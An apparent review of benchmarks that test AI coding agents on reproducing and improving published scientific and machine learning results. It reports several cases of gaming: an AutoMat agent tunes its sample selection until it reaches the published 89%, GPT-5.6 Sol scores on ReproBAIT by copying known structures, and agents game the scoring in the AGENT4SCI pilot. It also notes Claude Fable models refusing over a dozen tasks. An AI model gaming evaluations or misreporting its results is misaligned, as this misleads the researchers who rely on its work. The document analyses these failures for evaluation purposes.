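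Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high, with Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solving every task and several versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI solving 38 (97.4%). With so few tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%. The benchmark is therefore saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best agents by accuracy.

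Developers might have tuned their agents to these particular fields, so Nadgir and colleagues tested agents on 19 further tasks, including ten from engineering and five from physics. Twelve agent configurations scored between 84% and 100%. The final clean-up of this set covered only the tasks that agents had failed, which would tend to raise the scores, but the result is still encouraging for work on scientific code that already runs.

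High scores depend on a suitable harness. GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the harness in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score. Part of the reason is how agents respond to broken code. They succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause and made a targeted fix, but 68% of the time when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. The gap was almost the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, so it isn't just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks.

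Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised study on 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences, which they didn't select for reproducible code. Five co-authors made 50 attempts to reproduce a result, 25 alone and 25 with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working alone took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent, and five solo attempts hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the assisted attempts, the agent did all the work after the initial setup. The study is better evidence about everyday reruns than the benchmark score, but it measured time and didn't independently verify the answers.

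### One pinned number per paper

RECLAIM, from September 2026, covers both reruns and reimplementations. It has one target for each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference.

To build it, Salunkhe and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 papers. A language model read each one, identified its central claim and checked whether the code, data and weights were really accessible. This left 620 eligible papers, from which they took a pool of 200 for people to audit by hand. The final 100 fall into three tiers according to what the authors released:

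- Run (34 papers): code, data and weights are available.
- Retrain (33 papers): the weights are missing, so the agent has to train the model.
- Reimplement (33 papers): the code is missing, so the agent has to write it. The data are public.

The equal split is deliberate. Of the conference papers that the language model could verify, 33% belonged in Run, 44% in Retrain and 13% in Reimplement. The rest had no experiments to reproduce or depended on something inaccessible.

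The target is the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the paper's central claim. It is often smaller than the experiment the authors emphasise. Each paper has a budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (an H100 is a data-centre graphics processor), depending on how much compute the target is estimated to need. The budgets are generous, and agents usually left most of the compute unused.

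One target comes from a paper on SharpZO, a method that adapts a vision-language model to a new task by only running the model forwards. Ordinary training also runs it backwards to work out how to adjust it. The task is to tune CLIP ViT-B/16, a widely used model that links images and text, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, using 16 labelled images per class. The target accuracy is 79.42%.

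The agent gets the paper, links to the code, data and CLIP weights, and the number 79.42%. It has to work out the exact configuration from the paper. SharpZO is in the Run tier, but the released weights are those of the original CLIP model, so the agent still has to do the tuning. The SharpZO paper reports that this took 12.7 minutes on an A100, an older chip. Salunkhe and colleagues converted that to 0.07 H100-hours, so the 8-hour budget is more than a hundred times what the experiment should need.

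If the authors state a tolerance, the result has to fall within it. Otherwise it has to be within 5% of the published value, which for SharpZO would mean an accuracy between 75.4% and 83.4%. A language model then reads the logs and grades the attempt from 0 to 10:

- 8 to 10 means reproduced. Full marks require the right experiment, a result within tolerance, and either a fixed seed or an average over several runs.
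- 6 or 7 means partial. An accuracy of 75% from a faithful run would probably belong here.
- 2 to 5 covers real attempts that fell well short.
- 0 is for breaches of integrity, such as copying 79.42% from the paper and reporting it as a measurement.

The 5% rule is stricter for some quantities than for others. SharpZO's accuracy of 79.42% equals an error rate of 20.58%, but 5% of the accuracy is about 4 percentage points, while 5% of the error rate is about 1 point. An agent that measured 77% accuracy would pass if the benchmark used accuracy as the target but fail if it used the error rate.

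This matters a lot in scientific machine learning, where papers usually report small errors. None of Hans and Bilionis's three Burgers viscosity runs had an error within 5% of the published error, although two were more accurate than the original paper. It would surely be more sensible to use the viscosity itself as the target, since those two runs would then pass and the third, which was 7.3% off, would fail. RECLAIM avoids some of this problem because only 62 of its 100 targets are point values. Most of the others require the agent to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

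The four agents reproduced these shares of the papers:

| Model | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |

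The best rates are therefore 41% for Run, 27% for Retrain and 15% for Reimplement. They don't all belong to the same agent, and only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse at each successive tier. The difference between its Run and Retrain rates could easily be chance. Across all four agents, the rates were 23%, 22% and 10%. Missing weights made little difference overall, but every agent did worst when the code was missing. A common failure at that tier was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

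Missing code may not explain the whole drop, because the tiers contain different papers. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that the Reimplement targets needed 630 H100-hours in total, compared with 143 for the Run targets, and scores were generally lower on papers with larger compute budgets. A cleaner comparison would hide different amounts of code from the same papers, as the AutoExperiment benchmark does on a small scale.

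The rates are also imprecise. Each agent tried each paper only once, so the 95% interval is about 26% to 58% for the rate of 14 out of 34, and about 7% to 31% for 5 out of 33. These intervals don't account for the variation between repeated attempts at the same paper, which was large in Hans and Bilionis's study.

More importantly, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the rates don't show the best that agents could do in September 2026. They ran the four models they tested in the same simple harness so that differences in score would reflect the models. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but the CORE-Bench results suggest that some of them might do much better in a harness designed for them.

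### Why the percentages cannot be set side by side

| | PaperBench | CORE-Bench (corrected) | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Paper and clarifications, no author code | Working code and data | Paper and whatever the authors released |
| What the percentage counts | Weighted requirements met, averaged over papers | Tasks answered correctly | Papers whose pinned result was reproduced |
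| What a faithful near miss earns | Credit for code and execution | Nothing | Nothing in the rate, 6 or 7 in the 0–10 score |
| Best result in 12 hours, or at any tier | 24.4% (April 2025) | 100% (June 2026) | 41% (September 2026) |

The best Reimplement rate on RECLAIM, 15%, is not directly comparable with o1's 24.4% on PaperBench, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents had become worse at rebuilding papers. An agent could score 24.4% on PaperBench without fully reproducing any paper, while 15% on RECLAIM means that the agent obtained the required result for five of 33 papers.

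In RECLAIM, how successful an agent looks depends heavily on the measure used. Over the same 33 runs on Retrain papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27% of the targets, reached at least a partial result on 67%, and had an average grade of 5.45 out of 10. The measure can also change which agent looks better. Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced the same number of Retrain papers as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but had a higher average grade.

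CORE-Bench and RECLAIM's Run tier both give the agent the original code, and the gap between their scores of 100% and 41% has several possible causes. Siegel and colleagues had confirmed that the code in CORE-Bench ran and gave the expected answer. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the artifacts were available, but nobody reproduced the results on the machines that the agents used. Those machines had ARM processors, for which some software packages had no ready-made version. The models and harnesses also differed.

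A rerun test is best for finding out whether an agent can get unfamiliar software to work. It reveals little about whether the agent understands the method, since someone else has already implemented it. A pinned number tests whether every step from the paper to the result works, but a small numerical miss scores the same as a complete failure, and one number may cover only a small part of the paper. A rubric covers much more of the paper and shows how far the agent got, but code that looks correct can earn a lot of credit even when its results are wrong.

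That weakness is serious for a neural solver. The Schrödinger run that failed Hans and Bilionis's fixed threshold could still earn most of the code and execution credit under a PaperBench-style rubric, but it would fail outright under a rule that required an error near the published value.

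## Benchmarks built from papers in particular sciences

Most machine learning papers use much the same software, but a paper about a crystal or an antenna usually depends on a specialised simulator. The agent has to know how researchers in that field set up the simulator and when they would trust its output.

Density functional theory is a standard way to calculate a material's properties from quantum mechanics. It gives exactly the same answer every time with the same input file and software, which should make its results easy to reproduce, but papers rarely include the input file. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, note that papers also leave out settings that specialists take for granted, and that standard settings differ between programs.

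Convergence is a further difficulty. A simulator replaces a continuous problem with a finite one, for instance by dividing space into a grid, and the answer depends on how fine the grid is. Researchers refine the grid until the answer stops changing. The simulator returns a number whether or not the calculation has converged, and convergence doesn't guarantee that the calculation modeled the right object.

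Most tasks in these benchmarks involve a simulation or data analysis and don't require training a model. They are relevant to scientific machine learning only indirectly, since neural solvers often depend on simulators for training data and reference solutions. More direct evidence comes from some of the claims in AutoMat, a materials science benchmark, and from ReproBAIT, in which agents train biological models.

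### Mistakes in turning physics into code

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well agents reproduce the results of physics papers when they must write all the code themselves. It has 30 papers in 11 subfields, including plasma physics and quantum optics. More than 20 research groups at Peking University contributed the papers, and specialists first reproduced each paper's results.

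The agent gets the paper and a list of required outputs. Another agent compares the first agent's numbers with the specialists' and grades the work. Accuracy of the data counts for 60% of the score and the code for 30%. Understanding the method and producing all the required files count for 5% each.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34% over three attempts per paper. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for its code and 21% for its data. A complete reproduction required more than 90% in every category, and none of the six agents achieved this on any paper. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so the scores are dated, but the mistakes show how physics papers differ from others.

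Some errors came from notation. One task was to simulate quarks on a grid of points. The original paper wrote its equations in terms of the quark mass, but the agent used the parameter κ instead, as current software does. It then misread the paper's symbol k as κ, when k was the string tension, a measure of the force between quarks. As a result, the agent's code mixed two incompatible conventions.

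Other mistakes were small slips in otherwise reasonable code. In a task on ultrafast laser pulses, the agent didn't reorder its data before a Fourier transform, a mistake that doesn't cause an error message. The omission moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, out of its expected time window, and left intensities of practically zero.

A third agent simplified the physics. Its task was to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei with a method in which each particle moves in a field that all the particles create together, so the program has to keep updating the field until it agrees with the particles' positions. The agent used a fixed field instead. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV. The result might well have passed a benchmark that checked only the binding energies.

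Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause and rarely tested their code on a simple case with a known answer, though a physicist would normally do both.

### PaperBenchX: using each field's own simulators

PaperBenchX, which UniPat AI released in October 2026, mostly requires agents to operate the software that specialists use, whereas PRBench agents write their own programs. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes 93 tasks, each based on a different paper, in 12 research areas. The areas range from chemistry to robotics, but 70 of the tasks concern radio waves or light.

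The agent gets the paper, a working simulator and a specification that states which result to reproduce, under what conditions and with what evidence. The time limit ranges from 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. The agent can see the published values but not the tolerances, the rubric or the experts' solution. Experts spent about ten hours on each task, and a task entered the benchmark only if their solution ran successfully from a clean start.

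One public task concerns a grating made of thin layers that briefly traps light at certain wavelengths, which produces a sharp feature in the reflected spectrum. The agent must use Meep, a free electromagnetic simulator, to simulate one version of the grating without slots and four with slots of different widths. It must supply the raw spectra, fit the sharp features and repeat calculations with finer settings to show that the results have converged. If it can't identify a feature, it must report the feature as unresolved and may not fill in the paper's value.

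Each requirement in the rubric belongs to one of three stages:

- Modelling covers the physical system and its settings. For the grating, this includes having six layers and slots that go all the way through.
- Execution covers the simulations themselves. The simulator must really have run and left logs and raw data.
- Validation covers the final analysis and whether it supports the paper's claim. For the grating, one check is whether the light leaving the structure accounts for all the light that entered.

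The evaluators delete all the agent's results, restore its code in a fresh copy of the environment, rerun everything without internet access and grade only the new results. Programs check things like units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the ten contestants, judges requirements that call for scientific interpretation.

The requirements carry weights, as in PaperBench, and a reproduction is "complete" if it scores above 90%, so it can still miss a few minor ones. These are the results, with each score averaged over the 93 tasks:

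| Model | Complete reproductions | Average score | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 59% | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 58% | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 58% | 72% | 69% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 55% | 70% | 71% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 53% | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 49% | 62% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5 | 47% | 64% | 61% | 42% |
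| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7 | 45% | 60% | 58% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 41% | 51% | 52% | 37% |
| HY3 | 2 | 28% | 37% | 41% | 20% |

The two GPT models ran in Codex and the rest in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. GPT-6 Astra's 13 complete reproductions are 13.98% of the tasks, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 22%, so its lead over the two Fable models is weak evidence of a real difference. The Fable models refused 11 and 13 tasks, which Opus 5 did instead.

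Of the 93 tasks, 71 were not completed by any agent. Agents scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution in 304 runs, but only 53 of those runs were complete.

Wu and colleagues conclude that validation is the weakest stage. Validation does have the lowest scores, but it comes last, so its scores also reflect earlier mistakes. An agent that gets one dimension of an antenna wrong can lose a little credit for modelling and then fail every check on the antenna's performance, even if its analysis is competent.

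Something similar happened in a task on a smartphone with eight antennas. GPT-6 Astra ran the required simulations and got some secondary results right, but it missed the paper's main result, which concerned how well the antennas accept power without reflecting it. It had entered a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the model. Opus 5 missed the same result. Its simulations had converged on meshes of more than half a million cells, but this showed only that it had solved its own model accurately.

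Another task required simulating 39 variants of a device that passes light into an optical chip equally well for both polarisations. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. In one key case, its coupling for one polarisation was only 0.0474, so it failed to reproduce the equal coupling that the device was designed for. Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score on this task, 83.6%, but some of its simulations returned "not a number". Wu and colleagues recommend checking one case thoroughly before running the others, which would probably have caught both problems.

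Most of the tasks are conventional simulations, though a few involve learned models such as robot controllers. The 14% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent could reproduce a scientific machine learning paper. It is more relevant to the parts of such papers that need a trustworthy reference simulation.

### AutoMat: with and without the original files

AutoMat, from May 2026, is narrower than PaperBenchX but covers both simulations and learned models. Huang, Cao and colleagues started with ten papers in computational materials science, including some by team members. The original authors supplied files and instructions, which specialists turned into 85 claims, most of them numerical. The subjects include density functional theory, the motion of atoms, defects in metals and machine learning.

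The agent gets the claim, the paper and any files the specialists consider necessary, but not their step-by-step procedure. It can use up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours, plus an A100 GPU for machine learning claims. An LLM judge that can see the procedure inspects the agent's logs and files and gives a score from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as a success.

Of the five agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding on 53% of the claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, with 23%. The other three agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code with Kimi K2.5, and a purpose-built harness running Sonnet 4.6. The purpose-built harness had no clear advantage over Claude Code with the same model.

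GPT-5.4's result on AutoMat contrasts with its strong results in the same harness on CORE-Bench and in Hans and Bilionis's study. The tasks are very different, but 66% of GPT-5.4's AutoMat runs also left out necessary steps, and Hans and Bilionis's follow-up prompts may have helped to prevent such omissions in their study.

Results depended heavily on what the agent had to start from:

| Starting point | Mean score across agents | Success rate across agents |
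|---|---|---|
| Mainly the paper, sometimes with templates or examples | 1.5–3.0 | Near zero, except for Opus 4.6 |
| Essential code, data or trained models | 3.0–4.0 | 37–71% |
| Finished simulation output, which the agent has to interpret | – | 36–45% |

The first two rows contain different claims, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the extra files help. The judge probably also explains some of the gap, but not most of it. On a sample of 40 runs, it agreed fairly well with specialists overall, but it scored work from the paper 0.6 points lower than they did, and work from essential files only 0.15 points lower.

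Agents failed on more than half of the claims in the third row even though someone else had already produced the output, so running the simulation isn't the only obstacle.

Huang, Cao and colleagues also tested an agent that could read everything but not run anything. It named the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims, but for 28 claims it got the method and settings wrong despite understanding the claim well. As in PRBench, agents seem much better at understanding what a paper says than at working out exactly how the work was done.

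Materials science was the easiest of PaperBenchX's 12 areas, with an average score of 84% across agents, so the field isn't unusually hard in itself. That average covers only four tasks, on fairly standard quantities such as the surface energy of aluminium. PaperBenchX's agents were also newer than AutoMat's and had a specification of the evidence required, while AutoMat's had to work out more of the procedure for themselves.

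Some of their failures had little to do with deep scientific difficulty. One claim concerned defects in CsPbBr₃, a crystal of caesium, lead and bromine. For each element, the simulation needs a file called a pseudopotential, which stands in for the atom's inner electrons. The bromine file was version 1.4, and the agent assumed the other two were as well, but they were version 1. When the downloads failed, it concluded that the files were unavailable and never ran a calculation.

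In another attempt on the same material, the agent needed a crystal with one extra bromine atom, but the files described a crystal with an atom missing. It noticed the difference and started writing a script to build the right structure, but gave up after less than nine minutes, although the run could have lasted three days.

### The right accuracy on the wrong data

The most worrying AutoMat example counted as a success. It involved a claim from a paper on alloys that stay strong at high temperatures. The paper describes a neural network trained to predict how much of each of eight phases, or crystal structures, an alloy contains. A prediction is correct only if all eight values are within 0.07 of the true ones. The claim is that the network is about 89% accurate on test samples with a temperature between 1250 and 1450.

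The agent had the trained network and the test data, so it only had to select the right samples and measure the accuracy. But the inputs had been rescaled. The temperature T was stored in the last of the input columns as a number x, with

T = x × (1891 − 850) + 850

Solving for x at the two ends of the range gives

(1250 − 850) / 1041 = 0.384 and (1450 − 850) / 1041 = 0.576

The agent should therefore have selected the samples with x between 0.384 and 0.576 in the last column. Instead, it searched 35 columns for one that looked like a temperature and chose column 18. It then tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the combination that gave the accuracy closest to 89%.

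The agent's final accuracy was 88.94% on 8,411 samples. It had loaded the right network and coded the 0.07 rule correctly, but it had used the answer to choose the samples. The result therefore shows only that the network reaches 89% on some part of the test data, not how accurate it is between 1250 and 1450, which is what the claim was about.

The judge noticed the problem and gave the attempt 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour, but still gave it full marks for accuracy and 4 out of 5 overall, which counts as a successful reproduction. That seems too generous. A stricter test could require the accuracy in a second temperature range that the paper doesn't report. An agent that had found the right column would pass easily, while one that had tuned its selection to reach 89% would probably fail.

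### Rebuilding biological models from a description

ReproBAIT is the closest of these benchmarks to scientific machine learning, because the agent has to build and train a model. The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, released it in October 2026. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can rebuild a biological AI tool from limited information about it.

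Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes an amino acid sequence for a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures, and the benchmark tests only its simplest use. Both are open source. The third, which they don't name, is a molecular design tool with private code and weights.

The agent gets training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. It has 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. It may use any model design it likes, so the test is looser than a strict reimplementation. The score is the new tool's performance on one measure, as a percentage of the published tool's performance. Above 100% means that the new tool did better on that measure. The table gives the average of three attempts:

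| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Private tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran ProteinMPNN's official training code for 12 hours on the same kind of hardware, it reached 89% of the published performance. Three of the four agents scored higher on average when given the full paper. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they could adapt their training to the time limit and optimise for the measure they knew would be used to score them.

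The agents may also have remembered parts of ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. An LLM judge found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the private tool. This could help explain why Opus 5 did so well with only the abstract. Across all four agents, access to the full paper raised the average score from 84.5% to 92.2%.

The near-perfect scores on the private tool measure only whether the molecules it generates are chemically valid, which the published tool already achieves almost every time. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't claim that the agents matched the tool's broader usefulness.

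None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, a model that generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by returning known structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Opus 5 reached about 60% in two of its six attempts, but almost all of its proteins lacked β-sheets, a common structural element found in nearly all of RFdiffusion3's output. The 12-hour limit may have been too short, because the official training code scored 0% under it.

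These results matter for managed access, in which developers limit who can use a tool because it could also help someone cause harm. Some developers keep their code private for this reason or for commercial reasons. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding the code doesn't by itself guarantee control of what a tool can do. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

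But the experiment gave agents the training data, so it doesn't show what they could do without it. It also tested only narrow functions of three tools, and the agents had no clear success on the most complex one. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest studying controls on data as another way to reduce misuse, which is sensible because data is the main thing they didn't withhold.

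## Improving on published scientific models under a fixed budget

Some ReproBAIT agents beat a published tool while trying to rebuild it, but in AGENT4SCI, a set of tasks from October 2026, the agents' only goal is to beat the published model. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of four coding agents could raise the score on 20 scientific benchmarks. Two of the agents ran on Claude models, and the researchers came from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

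The benchmarks cover 11 fields and contain 25 tasks, such as forecasting forest carbon, finding volcanic cones on Mars and predicting how mutations affect a protein. The agent starts from a working copy of the published model, so it doesn't have to reproduce anything first.

### The budget and the score

For each task, the agent gets the paper, the code, the training data and, where available, validation data for checking its progress. It has 12 hours on eight H200 GPUs (96 GPU-hours) and no human help. Training one of the original models takes between a minute and 4.5 hours on a single H200, so the agent has time to try many variants.

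The agent never sees the test data. A separate agent uses it to score the submitted model. Zhong and colleagues adopted this precaution after agents gamed the scoring in a pilot study.

Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that suit this kind of search. The code and data had to be public, the model had to train within six hours on one H200, and the published result had to leave room for improvement. They selected only 10 of the 497 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track. The other 10 benchmarks came from sources including earlier years of the same track, the main NeurIPS 2025 conference and a journal. The results therefore apply to fairly small models with a clear score, which are only part of scientific machine learning.

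The measure of success is relative improvement. If b is the baseline score and s is the agent's score, then

improvement = (s − b) / |b| when higher scores are better
improvement = (b − s) / |b| when lower scores are better

so a positive number always means that the agent did better.

CarbonGlobe is a good example. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CarbonGlobe*, built the dataset from the Ecosystem Demography model, a simulator of forests that contributes to international carbon estimates. According to *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics* (2026), it covers 54,152 land sites. At each site, the simulator starts from forests of 15 different ages and runs for 40 years, giving seven quantities per year, including tree height and soil carbon. A machine learning model has to predict what the simulator would produce. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the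 error from 0.604 to 0.515:

(0.604 − 0.515) / 0.604 = 0.147, or 14.7%

The improved model imitates the simulator more closely. Whether it also forecasts real forests better depends on the simulator.

Relative improvement also depends on the unit of the score. SR-CACO-2, a benchmark for sharpening microscope images, uses decibels, which are logarithmic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score from 29.03 to 29.43 decibels, an improvement of 1.4%. The same change is a fall of about 9% in mean squared error, so the improvement would have looked about six times as large with that score. An average of relative improvements over 20 benchmarks combines results that depend on many such choices of score.

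### Two benchmarks carry the best average

All four agents improved on the baselines on average:

| Agent | Mean improvement | Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | Benchmarks improved | Benchmarks on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.4% | 18 of 20 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 6.0% | 19 of 20 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 4.4% | 14 of 20 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 16 of 20 | 2 |

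Each of the four models ran in its developer's own harness at the highest reasoning setting. None was still current by October 2026; PaperBenchX, from that month, included the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Opus owes its lead to two benchmarks. It improved PFDelta, on electricity grids, by 64.4% and Mars-Bench, on images of Mars, by 46.4%. Its improvements on all 20 benchmarks add up to 208.6 percentage points, of which these two supply 110.8. The average over the other 18 is

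(208.6 − 110.8) / 18 = 5.4%

which is lower than Sonnet's 6.0%. GPT-5.4's average barely changes because it gained little on either benchmark. Outside these two, a typical gain was about 5%, and the four agents were much closer together than the headline averages suggest.

Gemini's average somewhat overstates what a single run would achieve. On seven benchmarks, its first run ended without a saved model that could be scored, so Zhong and colleagues restarted the whole run. One benchmark, TIDMAD, took five attempts.

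### What "every benchmark improved" means

Zhong and colleagues report that on every benchmark, at least one of the four agents improved on the best published result. No single agent did so on all of them. For example, on LITHOS, a benchmark for identifying minerals in rock samples, Opus made the model 3.8% worse and Sonnet left it unchanged.

Taking the best of four scores on the same test data favours lucky runs, which matters when the gain is small. The best gains were 1.1% on ProteinGym, 1.4% on SR-CACO-2 and 1.5% on ATAT, a benchmark for classifying astronomical objects whose brightness changes. These gains could be real, but single runs are weak evidence for them.

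The starting point also needs care. Zhong and colleagues measured improvement from their own rerun of each published model and not from the number printed in the paper. The two differ by more than random variation on six benchmarks. The printed error for CarbonGlobe is 0.571, compared with 0.604 in the rerun, because the original authors had used test data to choose their final model. Zhong and colleagues set aside some training data for that purpose instead. Measured from the printed number, Opus's improvement would be

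(0.571 − 0.515) / 0.571 = 9.8%

On MassSpecGym, where the task is to identify molecules from their mass spectra, the rerun scored 16.14, higher than the paper's 14.64. GPT-5.4 scored 18.43, which is a 14.2% improvement over the rerun but would be a 25.9% improvement over the published score.

The rerun is a fairer baseline than the published score because it uses the same data and scoring rules as the agent's model. The best agent also beats the published score on all 20 benchmarks, so the main claim holds with either baseline. In a few cases, the published score is hardly comparable. For example, the public test set for GTPBD, a benchmark on mapping terraced fields, is missing the images for five countries.

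### Mostly familiar changes

Zhong and colleagues sorted the changes made by Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini into overlapping categories. The most common was tuning, or adjusting settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). Opus did this in 56% of its runs, Gemini in 48% and GPT-5.4 in 44%. Opus also changed the network's design in 44% of its runs, often by making it larger or replacing a major component. GPT-5.4 relied more on altering the input data, adding modified copies of the training examples, and changing the training objective. All three agents rarely made changes that drew on the science of the problem.

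Most of the gain on Mars-Bench came from replacing the published object detector. AGENT4SCI includes two Mars-Bench tasks, dividing images into types of terrain and drawing boxes around volcanic cones. For the cones, Opus replaced RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN. The score, which combines how many cones the detector finds with how many false alarms it raises, rose 84%, from 16.5 to 30.4. The overall gain of 46.4% is the average of the two tasks, which implies a gain of only about 9% on terrain.

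It was a good decision, but it didn't require a new idea, because *Mars-Bench* (Purohit, Gajera et al., 2025) had already tested Faster R-CNN on the same cones, along with RetinaNet and two other detectors. In the paper's main comparison, which kept the pretrained part of each detector fixed, YOLO11 performed best. RetinaNet may therefore have been an unusually easy baseline to beat. Sonnet and Gemini also improved on Mars-Bench by about 45%, so improvements were not hard to find.

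### Power flow: training on the equations

PFDelta comes closest to an improvement based on scientific knowledge. An electricity grid consists of points called buses, joined by lines. At each bus, the operator knows two of four quantities: the size of the voltage, its angle, the active power (which does useful work) and the reactive power (which flows back and forth). The power flow problem is to find the other two.

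The answer has to satisfy a physical law: the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PFΔ*, write the mismatch at bus i as

Δpᵢ = pᵢ − |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)
Δqᵢ = qᵢ − |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here p and q are the net active and reactive power at the bus, |v| is the size of the voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in angle between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines. The size of the total mismatch is

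|ΔSᵢ| = √(Δpᵢ² + Δqᵢ²)

If the active mismatch at a bus is 0.3 and the reactive mismatch is 0.4, the total mismatch |ΔSᵢ| is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The benchmark's score is the power balance loss, which is the average of |ΔSᵢ| over all buses and is zero for an exact solution.

The baseline, CANOS-PF, is a neural network that passes information along the lines of the grid. It is trained to match a conventional solver's solutions, with a penalty for violating the power equations. A network that closely matches the solver's voltages can still score badly because, as Rivera and colleagues point out, calculating power from slightly wrong voltages amplifies the error.

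In its default run, Opus added the benchmark's score to the training objective, squared as Δp² + Δq². Squaring removes the square root in the original formula, which becomes infinitely steep as the mismatch approaches zero and can disrupt training. Opus also tripled one weight in the objective and changed the learning rate schedule. The power balance loss fell from 0.39 to 0.14, a 64.4% improvement.

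In another run, with the extra instructions described below, Opus went much further. It recognised that the mismatch can be calculated from the known inputs and the network's predictions, without solved examples. It therefore trained the network mainly to balance the power rather than to copy the solver. Physics-informed networks use the same idea.

After training, Opus also used the network's prediction as a first guess and adjusted the voltages to bring the mismatch closer to zero. The loss fell to about 0.04, an improvement of 91.0%.

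Zhong and colleagues present this as their clearest case of domain insight. It certainly used the physics better than more tuning would have, but the main idea was already in the paper the agent had been given. Rivera and colleagues describe an earlier model, GraphNeuralSolver, that trains directly on the power balance equations, and they tested a version of it. CANOS-PF did better on average in their main tests, so Opus's contribution was to apply a known objective to a stronger network.

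The 91.0% also says little about practical value. The conventional Newton–Raphson method starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly. When it converges, its mismatch is around 0.000001, far below Opus's 0.04. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get a nearly perfect score on these small grids just by calling such a solver, because the benchmark doesn't count the time taken. (They used a larger grid and penalised slow answers in a later three-day experiment.)

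Speed is the reason for using a neural network here. The fastest network that Rivera and colleagues tested was about five times as fast as Newton–Raphson, with the network on a graphics card and the solver on an ordinary processor. Correcting each prediction afterwards reduces that advantage. A good first guess could also be useful apart from speed, because Newton–Raphson converged on only 65.7% of the test cases from its standard starting point on the 118-bus grid. A comparison at equal runtime, as McGreivy and Hakim recommend, would show whether Opus's hybrid is better than a solver given a good starting point.

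### Repeated runs and a tuning-only comparison

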